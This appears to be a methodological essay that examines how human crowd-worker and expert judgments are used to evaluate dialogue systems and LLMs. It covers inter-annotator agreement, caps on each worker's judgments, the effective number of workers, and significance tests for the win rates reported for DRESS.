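*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) compared the preferences of 23,404 American and British participants recruited through the website Prolific, where the researchers work. Each participant chatted with two AI models at once about a topic of their choice, then chose a winner or declared a tie on five criteria. The researchers ranked 28 models overall and within each demographic group. On average, a model's group rank differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. Between the same age groups in Britain, it fell from second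 to tenth.

Age therefore affects which models people like, but rankings can exaggerate small differences. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in votes could move one by several places. The study also cannot show whether people of the same age agree with one another, because everybody judged a different conversation. How often people declared a tie depended far more on the question they were asked than on their age. Ties rose from 9.7% among the youngest participants to 12.5% among the oldest, but ranged from 10% on the question about the overall winner to 65% on the one about trust, ethics and safety.

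*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* includes a survey in which people judged the same responses. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people to represent the populations of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four responses, three of which the researchers had selected to reflect different values. For example, one response to "I'm struggling with a loss" might appeal to the user's faith and another might be secular. The paper reports that preferences varied widely within all five countries, with many people on each side of both value divides it examined. But responses chosen to express opposing values are likely to divide people more than two ordinary replies to a message about a missed train.

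One smaller piece of evidence seems to favour the cultural explanation, but it is weak. Lubrano and colleagues point out that the lowest of their three kappas, −0.02, belonged to the two annotators who differed most in background, a woman aged 18 to 24 with anxiety and a man aged 25 to 34 with no diagnosis. With only three pairs, however, the most dissimilar pair has a one-in-three chance of getting the lowest kappa even if background is irrelevant.

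Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) report in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* that ratings of politeness and offensiveness differed significantly by age, gender and education. For example, two people aged 18 to 24 gave "Still not as scary as autism" the highest offensiveness rating, while most people over 45 gave it the lowest. But the links with offensiveness were weak. Dividing each chi-squared statistic for the 1,000 offensiveness ratings by its largest possible value gives a strength, on a scale from 0 to 100%, of about 2.3% for age, 1.3% for gender and 1.2% for education. Chance alone would produce about 0.7% for age. Nearly all of the variation is among people of the same age or among the comments.

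### Experts who disagree

Raters with similar training can also disagree widely, which suggests that differences in training are not the main reason for low agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to messages about mental health. They had similar training and used a shared, calibrated set of scoring rules on eight criteria. Their intraclass correlations ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and on one criterion Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad response is most dangerous, and least about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

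In interviews, each psychiatrist described a coherent approach. One put safety first, another wanted to keep the user engaged, and the third focused on the user's culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects these professional philosophies rather than measurement error. The interviews make this plausible, though people can also come up with a philosophy afterwards to explain a score. Some of the disagreement came from differences in strictness, with gaps between raters of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Much of this difference would cancel out in a pairwise comparison, so the psychiatrists might agree more about which of two responses is safer.

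Clinicians sometimes agree more closely. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental health chatbots, reports an average chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 between practising clinicians who rated the same simulated conversations. Like the three psychiatrists, these clinicians had calibrated their ratings beforehand, so calibration alone cannot explain their much higher agreement. The difference probably came from the questions. *VERA-MH* narrowed its questions and arranged them in a flow, and it credits these changes with helping AI judges match the clinicians. The two studies used different coefficients and different material, so their agreement scores are only roughly comparable.

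Experts may also have a standard that crowd workers lack. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts who judged different aspects of empathy had a median weighted kappa of 0.58. AI models tended to agree with the experts on the aspects where the experts agreed with each other (correlation 0.67), but this pattern was much weaker for crowd workers (0.17). This suggests that expertise changes how people judge a conversation. It does not show that crowd workers differ from one another because their training varies, which the explanation in the DRESS paper requires.

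### Teaching people to judge alike

Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, used a design that can measure the effect of training. Seven graduate students in clinical fields judged AI responses to people seeking mental health support, then judged a second round after a workshop to resolve their disagreements. The researchers calculated how much each reviewer's agreement with reference answers set by three experts improved. The reviewers they retained matched the reference answers 78.8% of the time, with an average weighted kappa between 0.65 and 0.67.

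These figures are high for judgments about conversation, but training may not fully explain them. Keeping only some of the reviewers can raise the average by itself. The kappas also measure how well reviewers reproduced the experts' answers, which the workshop trained them to do. Many of the questions concerned visible features, such as whether a response asked an open or a closed question, and recognising these is easier to teach than judging which reply is more interesting.

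A semester of training did not produce high agreement in a study of evaluative language. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had 24 linguistics students classify sentences from TED talks according to whether they expressed a feeling, judged a person's behaviour or assessed a thing. The students learned the underlying theory, did regular homework and practised in pairs. None of them were native speakers of English, which may have contributed to the disagreement. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may still have improved agreement.

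People may be unable to explain how they judge. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked nine experts who had scored business proposals to write down their criteria, then adapted an AI model to predict each expert's scores. Adding the written criteria to information about the expert's background made the predictions less accurate for seven of the nine. Lin and colleagues suggest that much of the experts' knowledge is tacit, in which case guidelines can pass on only part of an expert's standard. However, the experts wrote their criteria after scoring, and the method of adapting the model may have made poor use of them.

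None of these studies compared ordinary crowd workers' kappa before and after training. To test the effect of training on the DRESS evaluation, two new groups of workers could judge the same 300 items, one group with training and one without, for about $225 per group plus the cost of the training. If training raised kappa for appropriateness from 0.09 to 0.20, the difference would be about three standard errors, large enough to detect.

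### The 64 workers in the DRESS evaluation

The workers in the DRESS evaluation came from at most five countries, all mainly English-speaking, so they were probably less diverse than the groups in most of these studies of culture. Han and colleagues do not report how many came from each country, but the formula for mixed groups gives a rough estimate of how much nationality could have mattered.

Suppose the five countries supplied equal numbers of workers, so that two workers on an item came from the same country 20% of the time. If nationality mattered as much as region did for offensive comments, a kappa of about 0.10 within each country would fall to 0.09 overall. For informativeness, a kappa of 0.05 would fall to 0.04. Recruiting in only one country would hardly have changed either result.

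Differences between countries would have to be extreme to obscure even moderate agreement within them. With five equal groups, a kappa of 0.45 within each country would fall to 0.09 overall only if workers from different countries agreed no more than by chance, so that a Canadian's opinion of a reply would not help predict an Australian's. If 80% of the workers came from one country, an overall kappa of 0.09 would imply a kappa of only about 0.14 within countries, even if workers from different countries agreed only by chance.

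Age, politics and other differences within a country could add to the effect, but the studies that compared agreement within and between such groups found little difference on average. The workers' culture may also have differed from that of the conversations. Some of the responses in DailyDialog are set in China, such as "A postcard costs you five yuan". A cultural gap that all workers share does not make them disagree with one another, but it could make them misjudge the same response in the same way, which would make their judgments less valid and might even raise kappa.

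The claim about training is harder to assess because nobody recorded what the workers had learned. The paper describes no training for the task beyond the instructions on the screen. If the workers had none, they may all have been unsure what "informative" meant, but that would not be a difference between them. Their earlier jobs on the platform could have taught them different habits, as Santhanam and Shaikh suspected of their experienced workers.

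The explanation in the appendix is therefore only partly convincing. People who share a nationality or a profession do not reliably agree on subjective questions, so the mere fact that the workers differed in culture and training is a poor explanation for kappas of 0.09 and 0.04.

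## Limits on how many judgments one worker may give

Workers on an open crowdsourcing website choose how many tasks to take, so a few people can end up giving most of the judgments. Suppose one worker gives 108 of a study's 900 judgments. If that worker likes long replies and picks the wordier model 20 percentage points more often than other people, that model's win rate rises by 2.4 points. A cap of 20 judgments per worker would reduce the effect to 0.4 points.

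A cap on how many judgments one worker may give limits each worker's influence, but there is little reason to expect it to lower kappa. Han and colleagues nevertheless suggest that their cap may have contributed to the low kappas by making the group of workers more diverse.

### How unevenly workers share the work

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) examined three large image-labelling jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, each with more than 2,000 workers. The busiest 20% of workers did 92%, 91% and 89% of the work in the three jobs. In the largest job, describing parts of images, about 27 people did roughly a quarter of the tasks.

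Work can be divided just as unevenly in smaller projects. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three collections of texts that crowd workers had written to train and test language models. Five people wrote about 70% of CommonsenseQA, 53% of OpenBookQA and 22% of MNLI. A model could identify the most prolific CommonsenseQA writers from their questions alone, and accuracy on OpenBookQA fell by up to 23 points when the test questions came from people who had written none of the training questions. Workers who only pick the better of two responses have fewer ways to show personal habits, so these results are better evidence of unevenly divided work than of strong bias in pairwise comparisons.

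The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, also measures this unevenness. It is 0 if everybody does the same amount of work and close to 1 if one person does nearly all of it. The index is 0.42 for *TORQUE* (2020), a set of questions about the order of events in a text. *From Scarcity to Scale* (2026) reports 0.94 for a collection of Pashto speech with 6,654 speakers. The DRESS evaluation had 64 workers, 900 completed screens and a cap of 20 per worker, so its index cannot be higher than 0.29.

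Some developers deliberately concentrate the work among a few people. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers regularly sent their high-priority tasks to about 30 selected workers. About half of these workers came from Mechanical Turk, and they usually supplied 80 to 85% of the group's weekly comparisons. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) instead limited each of 599 people to a single batch of six samples.

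### The effective number of workers

The number of people who took part says little about whose habits shaped the result. A better figure is the effective number of workers:

effective number = (total judgments)² / (sum of the squared counts per worker)

The effective number of workers is the number of equally busy workers whose personal habits would average out as well as those of the actual group. It is 64 if 64 people do equal amounts of work, and close to 1 if one of them does nearly all of it.

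In the DRESS evaluation, the cap kept the effective number of workers between about 46 and 64. The most uneven division it allows is 44 workers with 20 screens each and 20 workers with one screen each. The squared counts add up to 44 × 400 + 20 = 17,620, and 900² / 17,620 is about 46. Without a cap, five of the 64 workers might have completed 60% of the screens, or 108 each, and the effective number would have been about 13.

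With a cap, the effective number of workers is at least the total number of judgments divided by the cap. *Crowdsourcing for Beyond Polarity Sentiment Analysis A Pure Emotion Lexicon* (2017) describes a project that collected about 80,000 judgments about which emotions words evoke. The researchers capped each person at 660 judgments so that at least 100 people would take part. More than 180 did, and although the busier half gave 85% of the judgments, the effective number was at least 121.

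The published figures allow similar estimates for the other projects:

| Project | Workers | Division of work | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | Five people wrote 70% | At most 10 |
| OpenBookQA | 84 | Five people wrote 53% | At most 12 |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | About 30 | Half of them gave 80 to 85% | At most about 22 |
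| Han and colleagues (DRESS) | 64 | Cap of 20 | 46 to 64 |
| MNLI | 380 | Five people wrote 22% | At most 67 |
| *Crowdsourcing for Beyond Polarity Sentiment Analysis A Pure Emotion Lexicon* | Over 180 | Cap of 660 | At least 121 |
| *PrivacyAlign* | 599 | Six samples each | 599 |

### How worker bias affects the win rate

The effective number determines how much error worker bias adds to a win rate:

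1. Let m be the win rate that a system would get from all available workers, and m + b the rate that it gets from one particular worker. The bias b varies between workers with standard deviation σ.
2. A worker who gives n of the N judgments shifts the study's win rate by b × n / N.
3. If the workers' biases are independent, the variances of these shifts add up to σ² times the sum of n², divided by N².
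4. This equals σ² divided by the effective number, so the standard error from worker bias is σ divided by the square root of the effective number.

Nobody has measured σ for the DRESS workers, but 0.15 is a reasonable value to try. At that value, about two thirds of workers would have chosen DRESS between 20% and 50% of the time, around an average of 35%. Worker bias would then add an error of about 2 percentage points to the win rate with the cap, and 4 points if five people had given 60% of the judgments. The smaller error matters because DRESS led its rivals by only six to eight points overall.

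The cap of 20 screens per worker protected the six individual comparisons much less. Each comparison had only 150 judgments per criterion, so eight people could have supplied them all. In that case, worker bias would add an error of 0.05 to that comparison's win rate. The paper does not report how many people judged each pairing. A cap of three screens per worker in each comparison would have guaranteed an effective number of 50 workers for each one, and no worker would have completed more than 18 screens in total.

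Adding items does not reduce this error if the same few people judge them. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) demonstrates the problem with simulated ratings of computer-written summaries. The simulated systems were equally good on average, but individual judges preferred different ones. Each simulated study had 100 documents and three judgments per summary. When the same three people judged everything, ordinary significance tests gave false positives in about 40% of trials instead of the intended 5%. With 60 people, the rate was about 8%.

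Many readers cannot check for this problem. Steen and Markert surveyed papers on summarisation systems and found that only 6 of 49 crowdsourced evaluations fully described who had judged what. If a paper mentions only 100 summaries with three judgments each, the number of judges could be anywhere from three to 300. Han and colleagues at least report both the number of workers and the cap on judgments per worker.

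This kind of error seems to matter less on some large platforms. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analyses human preferences between AI models, including votes from Arena, and treats the judgments as independent. It reports negligible correlations between judgments for pairs of models with plenty of votes, which is what the formula predicts if many people each cast only a few.

### Whether the cap lowered kappa

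A cap brings more people into the study, but every item still has three judges. If every pair of workers is equally likely to agree, expected agreement is the same whether the three judges come from a pool of 10 or 64.

(There is a tiny effect in the other direction. Worker bias lowers Fleiss' kappa slightly more when a few people dominate. With a standard deviation of 0.15 for each answer, raising the effective number from 13 to 46 would increase kappa by about 0.005.)

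A larger pool makes kappa depend less on which workers happen to be in it. Three people form only three pairs, and their tastes may be similar or very different. Sixty-four workers can form far more pairs, so kappa is a better estimate of how much workers of this kind agree.

A cap can lower kappa if the busiest workers agree with one another more than other workers do, perhaps because they learned the same conventions from earlier tasks. Suppose that, without a cap, five workers give 60% of the judgments and the website assigns items at random. About 34% of the pairs of judgments on the same item then come from two of these five. If kappa is 0.3 for these pairs and 0.09 for all others, it is 0.16 overall. With a cap of 20 judgments per worker, only about 1% of pairs come from two of the five, and overall kappa is 0.09.

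A cap raises kappa if the busiest workers are careless. If the same five people click at random, both workers are careful in about 14% of pairs without a cap and about 79% with the cap. In that case, a kappa of 0.09 with the cap would have been 0.02 without it.

The DRESS evaluation had no group without a cap, so nobody knows which of these situations is closest to the truth. But in the first calculation, kappa for appropriateness without a cap would have been only about 0.40 even if the five busiest workers had agreed perfectly with one another, and near-perfect agreement is implausible on a subjective question. Han and colleagues may well be right that the cap made the group more diverse, but that alone does not account for a kappa of 0.09.

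Comparing agreement among workers who reached the cap with agreement among those who stopped early would have tested the idea at no extra cost. The most direct test would be to have new workers judge the same 300 items twice, once with a cap and once without.

### What a cap costs and what it cannot do

A cap limits how much any one worker's quirks affect the result, but it doesn't reduce a bias that all workers share. If everyone mistakes length for informativeness and this adds five percentage points to the wordier model's win rate, the error is still five points with 900 different workers. Reducing it would require a better question or different kinds of judges.

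A strict cap also gives workers less practice, but this probably matters little. Hata and colleagues followed people who completed at least 100 tasks and found that their accuracy hardly changed. When checking questions and answers about images, workers agreed with the majority 88.1% of the time at the start and 89.0% at the end. In *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014), workers who marked disease names in at least 100 abstracts had an average accuracy score of 0.79, compared with 0.76 for all workers. Practice may have helped them, or less accurate workers may have stopped sooner. Both studies used tasks with right answers, so practice could matter more or less when workers judge how informative a reply is.

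The more serious drawback is that researchers learn too little about each worker to recognise careless ones. Suppose one screen in ten is a control item. A worker with 20 screens sees two, and someone who picks at random among three options passes both one time in nine. A worker with 108 screens sees about 11, and a guesser has practically no chance of passing them all. With six samples per person, as in *PrivacyAlign*, many workers would see no control item. *PrivacyAlign* instead required a written explanation of at least 12 words for every choice.

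Hata and colleagues report a more encouraging result, but it doesn't carry over well to preferences. They used a worker's first five tasks to predict the worker's accuracy in the last tenth, with an average error of 3.4%. However, each checking task contained 50 votes, so five tasks provided 250 answers, and the researchers could compare each answer with a majority verdict that was nearly always right. In a pairwise comparison, a worker who disagrees with the majority may just have different taste.

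Every additional worker also has to find the task and read the instructions, so Steen and Markert consider one document per person statistically ideal but unrealistic. As a compromise, they gave each of their 60 judges a block of five documents, with five summaries of each.

### Correcting for lenient workers

Researchers can also estimate each worker's habits and correct for them. Kulikov and Miller, whom Han and colleagues cite to defend their own low kappas, combined a cap with such a correction. They compared three ways for the same dialogue model to choose its words. Greedy search picks the most likely next word, beam search tracks several possible sentences at once, and iterative beam search repeats beam search to find more varied sentences. For comparison, they also collected scores, again from 1 to 4, for conversations with another person. No worker could have more than six conversations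 per method. In all, 41 workers took part in 201 conversations.

The correction assumes that a score consists of the quality of the system, the leniency of the worker, and chance:

S = M + B + noise

S is the score that a worker gives a system, M is the system's underlying quality, and B is the worker's leniency. The noise has a standard deviation of 1. The model starts from the assumptions that B averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the average of M could be anywhere from 1 to 4. All the scores are then used to calculate which values of M and B are plausible. If a worker rates every system a point higher than other people do, the extra point is counted as leniency.

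The correction changed the results noticeably:

| Partner in the conversation | Raw score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Model with greedy search | 2.56 ± 0.98 | 2.30 ± 0.24 |
| Model with beam search | 2.67 ± 0.86 | 2.70 ± 0.27 |
| Model with iterative beam search | 2.80 ± 0.90 | 2.67 ± 0.23 |
| Human | 3.62 ± 0.71 | 3.37 ± 0.22 |

Greedy search trailed beam search by 0.11 points before the correction and by 0.40 afterwards, and the lead of iterative beam search over ordinary beam search disappeared. The margins in the corrected column are about a quarter the size of those in the raw column because they show the uncertainty about a system's quality, whereas the raw margins show how much individual scores varied. The corrected scores are less certain than the raw averages, which have standard errors of only 0.10 to 0.14, because the correction allows for not knowing exactly how lenient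 each worker was.

Kulikov, Lee and Cho (2019), in *Multi-Turn Beam Search for Neural Dialogue Modeling*, used the same cap and a similar correction on a larger scale, with 332 workers, 1,516 conversations and 29 versions of the search. Each worker had fewer than five conversations on average, which is very little data for estimating one person's leniency. This kind of model compensates by assuming that most workers are close to average.

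Kulikov and Miller's work supports Han and colleagues less than one would expect from the citation. Kulikov and Miller reported scores but no kappa, so their results cannot show what kappa to expect from crowd workers. The leniency they corrected for also largely cancels out in a pairwise comparison.

A worker's preference for one system's style does not cancel out. A worker who enjoys chatty replies will favour a chatty system on every item, however lenient or strict that worker is in general. Steen and Markert point out that the leniency model leaves out such preferences. Their own model of summary ratings estimates both how generous each judge is and which systems that judge prefers.

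A similar model for the DRESS evaluation could not estimate individual workers' tendencies precisely. If a worker completed 14 screens, the share of wins they gave DRESS would have a standard error of about 13 points from chance alone, almost as much as the 15 points by which workers' real tendencies might differ. The model could still estimate how much workers vary as a group, which is enough to calculate a more accurate margin of error for the win rate.

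### Removing workers who disagree

Some researchers exclude workers whose answers differ too much from everyone else's. In *Relevance of Unsupervised Metrics in Task-Oriented Dialogue for Evaluating Natural Language Generation*, Sharma, El Asri and colleagues (2017) asked 18 people to rate the appropriateness of responses from restaurant-search systems. They removed seven people with kappas below 0.1 and reported agreement among the other 11. All 55 pairs of remaining raters had a kappa above 0.1, and 28 of them were above 0.3, which the researchers call fair agreement.

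These kappas describe a group that the researchers selected for agreement. Eighteen people form 153 pairs, and the published figures leave out 98 of them, probably including most of the pairs that agreed least. Even if all 18 people had been equally reliable, some would have had low kappas by chance, and removing them would have raised the average.

The selection can also remove workers with a minority taste. Suppose 18 workers are all careful, but 12 like detailed replies and six like brief ones. Cohen's kappa is 0.4 for two workers with the same taste and 0 for two with different tastes, so the average over all pairs is 0.21. A worker who likes detail has an average kappa of 0.26 with the other 17, and one who likes brevity has 0.12. Removing everyone below 0.2, the threshold that Lowe and colleagues used, excludes all six workers who like brevity and raises the average kappa to 0.4.

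Removing the second group also changes the win rate. If the first group chooses the more detailed system 70% of the time and the second group 30%, that system wins 57% of comparisons among all workers but 70% after the removal. The study then looks more reliable and shows a clearer preference, but its results no longer represent everyone who took part.

Removing individual judgments can inflate agreement even more. In *Designing Precise and Robust Dialogue Response Evaluators*, Zhao, Lala and Kawahara (2020) had 185 workers rate the appropriateness of 900 responses from 1 to 5, with four ratings per response. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.431. After they removed 895 of the 3,600 ratings as outliers, alpha rose to 0.815, which they took as a sign that the remaining data were reliable.

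The filter compares each rating with the median rating for the same response. It removes a rating if its distance from that median is greater than the median distance. For example, if four workers give 1, 3, 3 and 5, the median is 3 and the distances are 2, 0, 0 and 2, with a median of 1. The filter therefore removes the 1 and the 5, leaving two identical ratings for a response whose original ratings spanned the whole scale.

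If every worker picked a number from 1 to 5 at random, filtering out extreme ratings would remove about 30% of the data and raise alpha from 0 to roughly 0.5, which would pass for moderate reliability. Zhao and colleagues wanted cleaner data to train an automatic judge of responses, and the filter may serve that purpose. But the alpha of 0.431 before filtering is the better measure of how much their workers agreed.

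A researcher can use one half of the items to decide which unreliable workers to remove, then calculate kappa on the other half. This keeps lucky agreement in the first half from inflating kappa, but it would still exclude workers with minority tastes.

It is safer to exclude workers for reasons unrelated to how often they agree with others. *PlaylistEval* (2026), in which three people chose between two answers about a video, made 10% of the questions trivially easy and discarded all ratings from anyone who failed one. *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (2020) excluded 51 of its 602 workers for spending less than 4.5 seconds per sentence. Speed is a crude criterion, but it doesn't favour workers who share the majority's taste.

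Whatever the criterion, there may be no natural cut-off for removing workers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how consistently people answered related questions, compared with random answers. Most were more consistent than chance, but consistency varied gradually from person to person, so any cut-off separates people who are almost equally reliable. A researcher who removes workers should therefore report the kappa and the win rate before and after the removal.

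## What low agreement does to a preference result

Low agreement does more harm when a researcher wants to know which reply is better in a single conversation than when they want to know which of two systems people prefer. To compare the systems, the researcher averages all the judgments, for example 150 of them on 50 conversations, and low agreement hardly affects the precision of that average. But only three of those judgments are about any one conversation, and if agreement is low, they are very weak evidence of which reply is better.

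### The precision of a win rate

Three workers who judge the same item provide less information than three who judge different items, because an item that happens to favour one system tends to get the same vote from all three. Kappa measures the strength of this tendency, since it is the share of the variation in votes that lies between items.

1. Score each judgment 1 if the system wins and 0 otherwise. If the win rate is p, each score has a variance of p(1 − p).
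2. The scores of two workers on the same item have a covariance of κp(1 − p).
3. The total score on an item with n workers combines n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, so its variance is np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)κ].
4. Over N items, the variance of the win rate is therefore p(1 − p) / (Nn) × [1 + (n − 1)κ].

Without the part in square brackets, this is the variance for Nn independent judgments. Dividing the number of judgments by that part, the variance factor, gives the number of independent judgments that would be equally precise. For 50 items with three workers each, the results are:

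| Kappa | Variance factor | Independent judgments that 150 are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 150 |
| 0.04 | 1.08 | 139 |
| 0.09 | 1.18 | 127 |
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 68 |
| 1 | 3 | 50 |

The win rate is more precise at a kappa of 0.09 than at 0.6, because repeated judgments on an item add less information when workers agree more. If workers always agree, the second and third judgments add none.

This calculation treats the 50 items as a sample of all the conversations the systems might face, and researchers nearly always want their results to apply to those other conversations. A developer who cares only about these 50 can ignore the differences between them. The variance factor is then 1 − κ, so higher agreement makes the result more precise. At a kappa of 0.09, 150 judgments are as informative as 165 independent ones, and at 0.6 they are as informative as 375.

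The cause of the low agreement still matters because it can shrink the lead that the study has to detect. According to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, a study needs about 2.63/δ² decisive judgments (those that are not ties) for a 90% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, where δ is the distance between the win rate and 50%. A true win rate of 60% requires 263 decisive judgments. If 30% of the workers guess, the win rate falls to 57% and the requirement rises to 537. Guessing raises the requirement by the same factor by which it lowers kappa. More judgments can compensate for guessing, but if workers disagree because their tastes differ, a small lead is the correct result.

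Judgments by the same worker are not independent either. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) allows for both kinds of dependence. Seven people compared the same 60 pairs of stories, and the statistical model included a separate adjustment for each pair and each person. The margins of error therefore reflect that some pairs are lopsided and some people lean towards one system.

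Correlation between judgments is most harmful when it affects all the judgments in a study. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* gives the example of a true win rate of 55%, which takes about 1,050 independent judgments to detect. If every pair of judgments had a correlation of just 0.001, no number of judgments would be enough. Correlation within groups of three is much less harmful because it can at most triple the variance.

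### Significance tests for the DRESS evaluation

A sign test leaves out the ties and calculates how often a fair coin would split the remaining judgments at least as unevenly. The published percentages from Han and colleagues, converted back into counts, give these two-sided p-values:

| DRESS against | Appropriateness: wins–losses | p | Informativeness: wins–losses | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 53–37 | 0.11 | 54–42 | 0.26 |
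| MMI | 60–52 | 0.51 | 61–54 | 0.58 |
| CVAE | 67–45 | 0.047 | 55–54 | 1.00 |
| EDF | 53–37 | 0.11 | 49–35 | 0.16 |
| NT | 42–38 | 0.74 | 56–39 | 0.10 |
| AdaLabel | 43–36 | 0.50 | 49–47 | 0.92 |
| All six | 318–245 | 0.002 | 324–271 | 0.03 |

Only one of the twelve separate comparisons, the one with CVAE on appropriateness, is even barely significant at the 5% level. One such result in twelve could easily be due to chance. A strict correction for twelve tests would require a p-value below about 0.004.

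Han and colleagues admit that they had too few judgments to get a significant result in every comparison. This understates the problem, because eleven of their twelve comparisons did not reach significance.

The study was too small for its nonsignificant results to show that the systems are equally good. On appropriateness, workers who had a preference chose DRESS over its rivals 56.5% of the time overall. If that were the true rate against every rival, a comparison with about 94 decisive judgments, the average here, would produce a significant result only about one time in five.

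The pooled results are stronger, but they measure whether workers prefer DRESS to these six other systems on average, so they cannot show that it beats any particular one. They also cover only one trained copy of each system, because the authors ran the experiment once.

The sign test assumes independent judgments, but these were not independent because three workers judged each item. Correcting for this raises the pooled p-value for appropriateness from 0.002 to between 0.005 and 0.01, depending on how much of the agreement was about ties. For informativeness, it rises from 0.03 to between 0.04 and 0.05. The comparison with CVAE is no longer significant.

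Reusing the same conversations could have a larger effect. All the systems always chose the most likely next word, so DRESS gives the same reply whenever it sees the same conversation. The paper does not state whether the same 50 conversations were used for all six rivals. If they were, each DRESS reply was judged for appropriateness 18 times. If judgments of the same reply in different comparisons were also half as strongly correlated as judgments within one comparison, the pooled p-value for appropriateness would be about 0.02.

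Differences in workers' tastes add further uncertainty. The cap on annotations kept the effective number of workers between 46 and 64. If the lead each worker would give DRESS varied with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the p-value would be about 0.02 for appropriateness and nearly 0.1 for informativeness. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the p-value for appropriateness would also be about 0.1. Nobody has measured this variation. The overall preference for DRESS on appropriateness is therefore fairly credible, while the one on informativeness could disappear under modest corrections, and low kappa is not the main weakness of either result.

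### Significant rankings with low kappas

A larger study shows that workers can produce a clear ranking even when their agreement is low. In *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems*, Lee, Lim and Sedoc (2020) compared ten dialogue systems on five sets of prompts, four with 200 prompts and one with 1,000. Usually three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged each pair of replies, and they could choose a tie. Fleiss' kappa was between 0.1 and 0.5, yet many of the differences between systems were statistically significant. Blender and DialoGPT generally did best. Lee and colleagues cite Amidei, Piwek and Willis to explain that a significance test does not require agreement between annotators.

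They also report how often all three workers agreed, how often two agreed against the third, and how often all three differed. Together with the shares of votes, this is enough to calculate kappa for individual comparisons:

| A against B | Prompts | A wins | B wins | Tie | Kappa (calculated) | Reported p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blender against DC-NeuralConversation | 1,000 | 43% | 33% | 24% | 0.01 | 0.0 |
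| Human replies against Blender | 200 | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0.03 | 0.0 |
| Human replies against Transformer | 200 | 63% | 21% | 16% | 0.24 | 0.0 |
| Transformer against CakeChat | 200 | 37% | 36% | 27% | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Blender against ConvAI2 | 200 | 35% | 37% | 28% | −0.02 | 0.35 |

Blender beat DC-NeuralConversation by ten percentage points in a comparison where the workers' kappa was 0.01, lower than either kappa in the DRESS evaluation. With about 3,000 judgments, that lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. The workers who compared Transformer with CakeChat agreed more, with a kappa of 0.13, but had no overall preference.

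Several of these kappas are below the published range of 0.1 to 0.5. Lee and colleagues may have pooled comparisons or recorded votes by screen position, and either can raise kappa.

Their p-values need some caution. None is above 0.48, which suggests one-sided tests, and two-sided tests would roughly double them. At least one also looks wrong. DialoGPT beat another system by 51% to 35% on one set of 200 prompts, but the reported p-value is 0.36. A sign test on about 600 judgments gives a p-value below 0.001.

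The result for Blender and ConvAI2 surprised Lee and colleagues, because ConvAI2 was a much weaker system. They found 54 cases in which workers had chosen the clearly worse reply, all from the same seven workers. On average, these workers' answers correlated negatively with other people's. Lee and colleagues suspect random guessing, but note that seven such workers could also occur by chance among about a thousand participants.

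Guessing alone doesn't explain the result. Someone who picks at random between a good and a bad reply chooses the good one as often as the bad one. If the seven guessed, they probably also cast about 54 votes for the better replies, and removing all their votes would leave the two systems about as close as before. To reverse a real preference, they would have had to choose the worse reply systematically, for example because they misread the instructions. Their negative correlation with other workers is weak evidence that they did, because Lee and colleagues found them by looking for odd votes.

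### Verdicts on single items

By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of three workers has a reliability of only 0.23 for appropriateness and 0.11 for informativeness. These figures determine how far a researcher should trust the votes on one item. The best estimate of the share of all available workers who would choose DRESS lies between DRESS's overall share and its share of the three votes:

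estimate = overall share + reliability × (share on this item − overall share)

DRESS won 35% of all judgments of appropriateness. The estimate of its win rate on a single item rises only to 50% if all three workers choose it, and is 43% if two do and 27% if none do. For informativeness, even a unanimous vote raises the estimate only from 36% to 43%. A researcher who treated the items with unanimous votes as clear victories for DRESS would mostly be selecting items on which the workers agreed by chance.

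Majority labels hide this uncertainty because they record only the most popular answer. In a simple model, workers choose between A and B with no ties, both answers are equally popular overall, and the share of workers who prefer A varies between items according to a beta distribution, a standard curve for proportions. The majority of three workers then matches the majority of all available workers on about 67% of items at a kappa of 0.09 and 62% at 0.04, compared with 90% at 0.6 and 50% for a coin toss.

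When workers can choose a tie, some items have no majority because all three workers give different answers. A similar model for three answers suggests that this happened in the DRESS evaluation on about one item in six for appropriateness and one in five for informativeness.

Having 41 workers per item would be enough to raise the reliability for appropriateness to 0.8. Even then, in the model with two answers, the majority would be wrong on about 15% of items, mostly those on which opinion is almost evenly split.

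*Whose Gold?* shows that labels can change while a ranking stays the same. It uses MultiPref, in which two crowd workers and two experts judged each pair of responses from six AI models. On the 2,885 pairs where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the groups gave different labels on 23.6% and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. But the six models ranked in the same order under both groups' labels.

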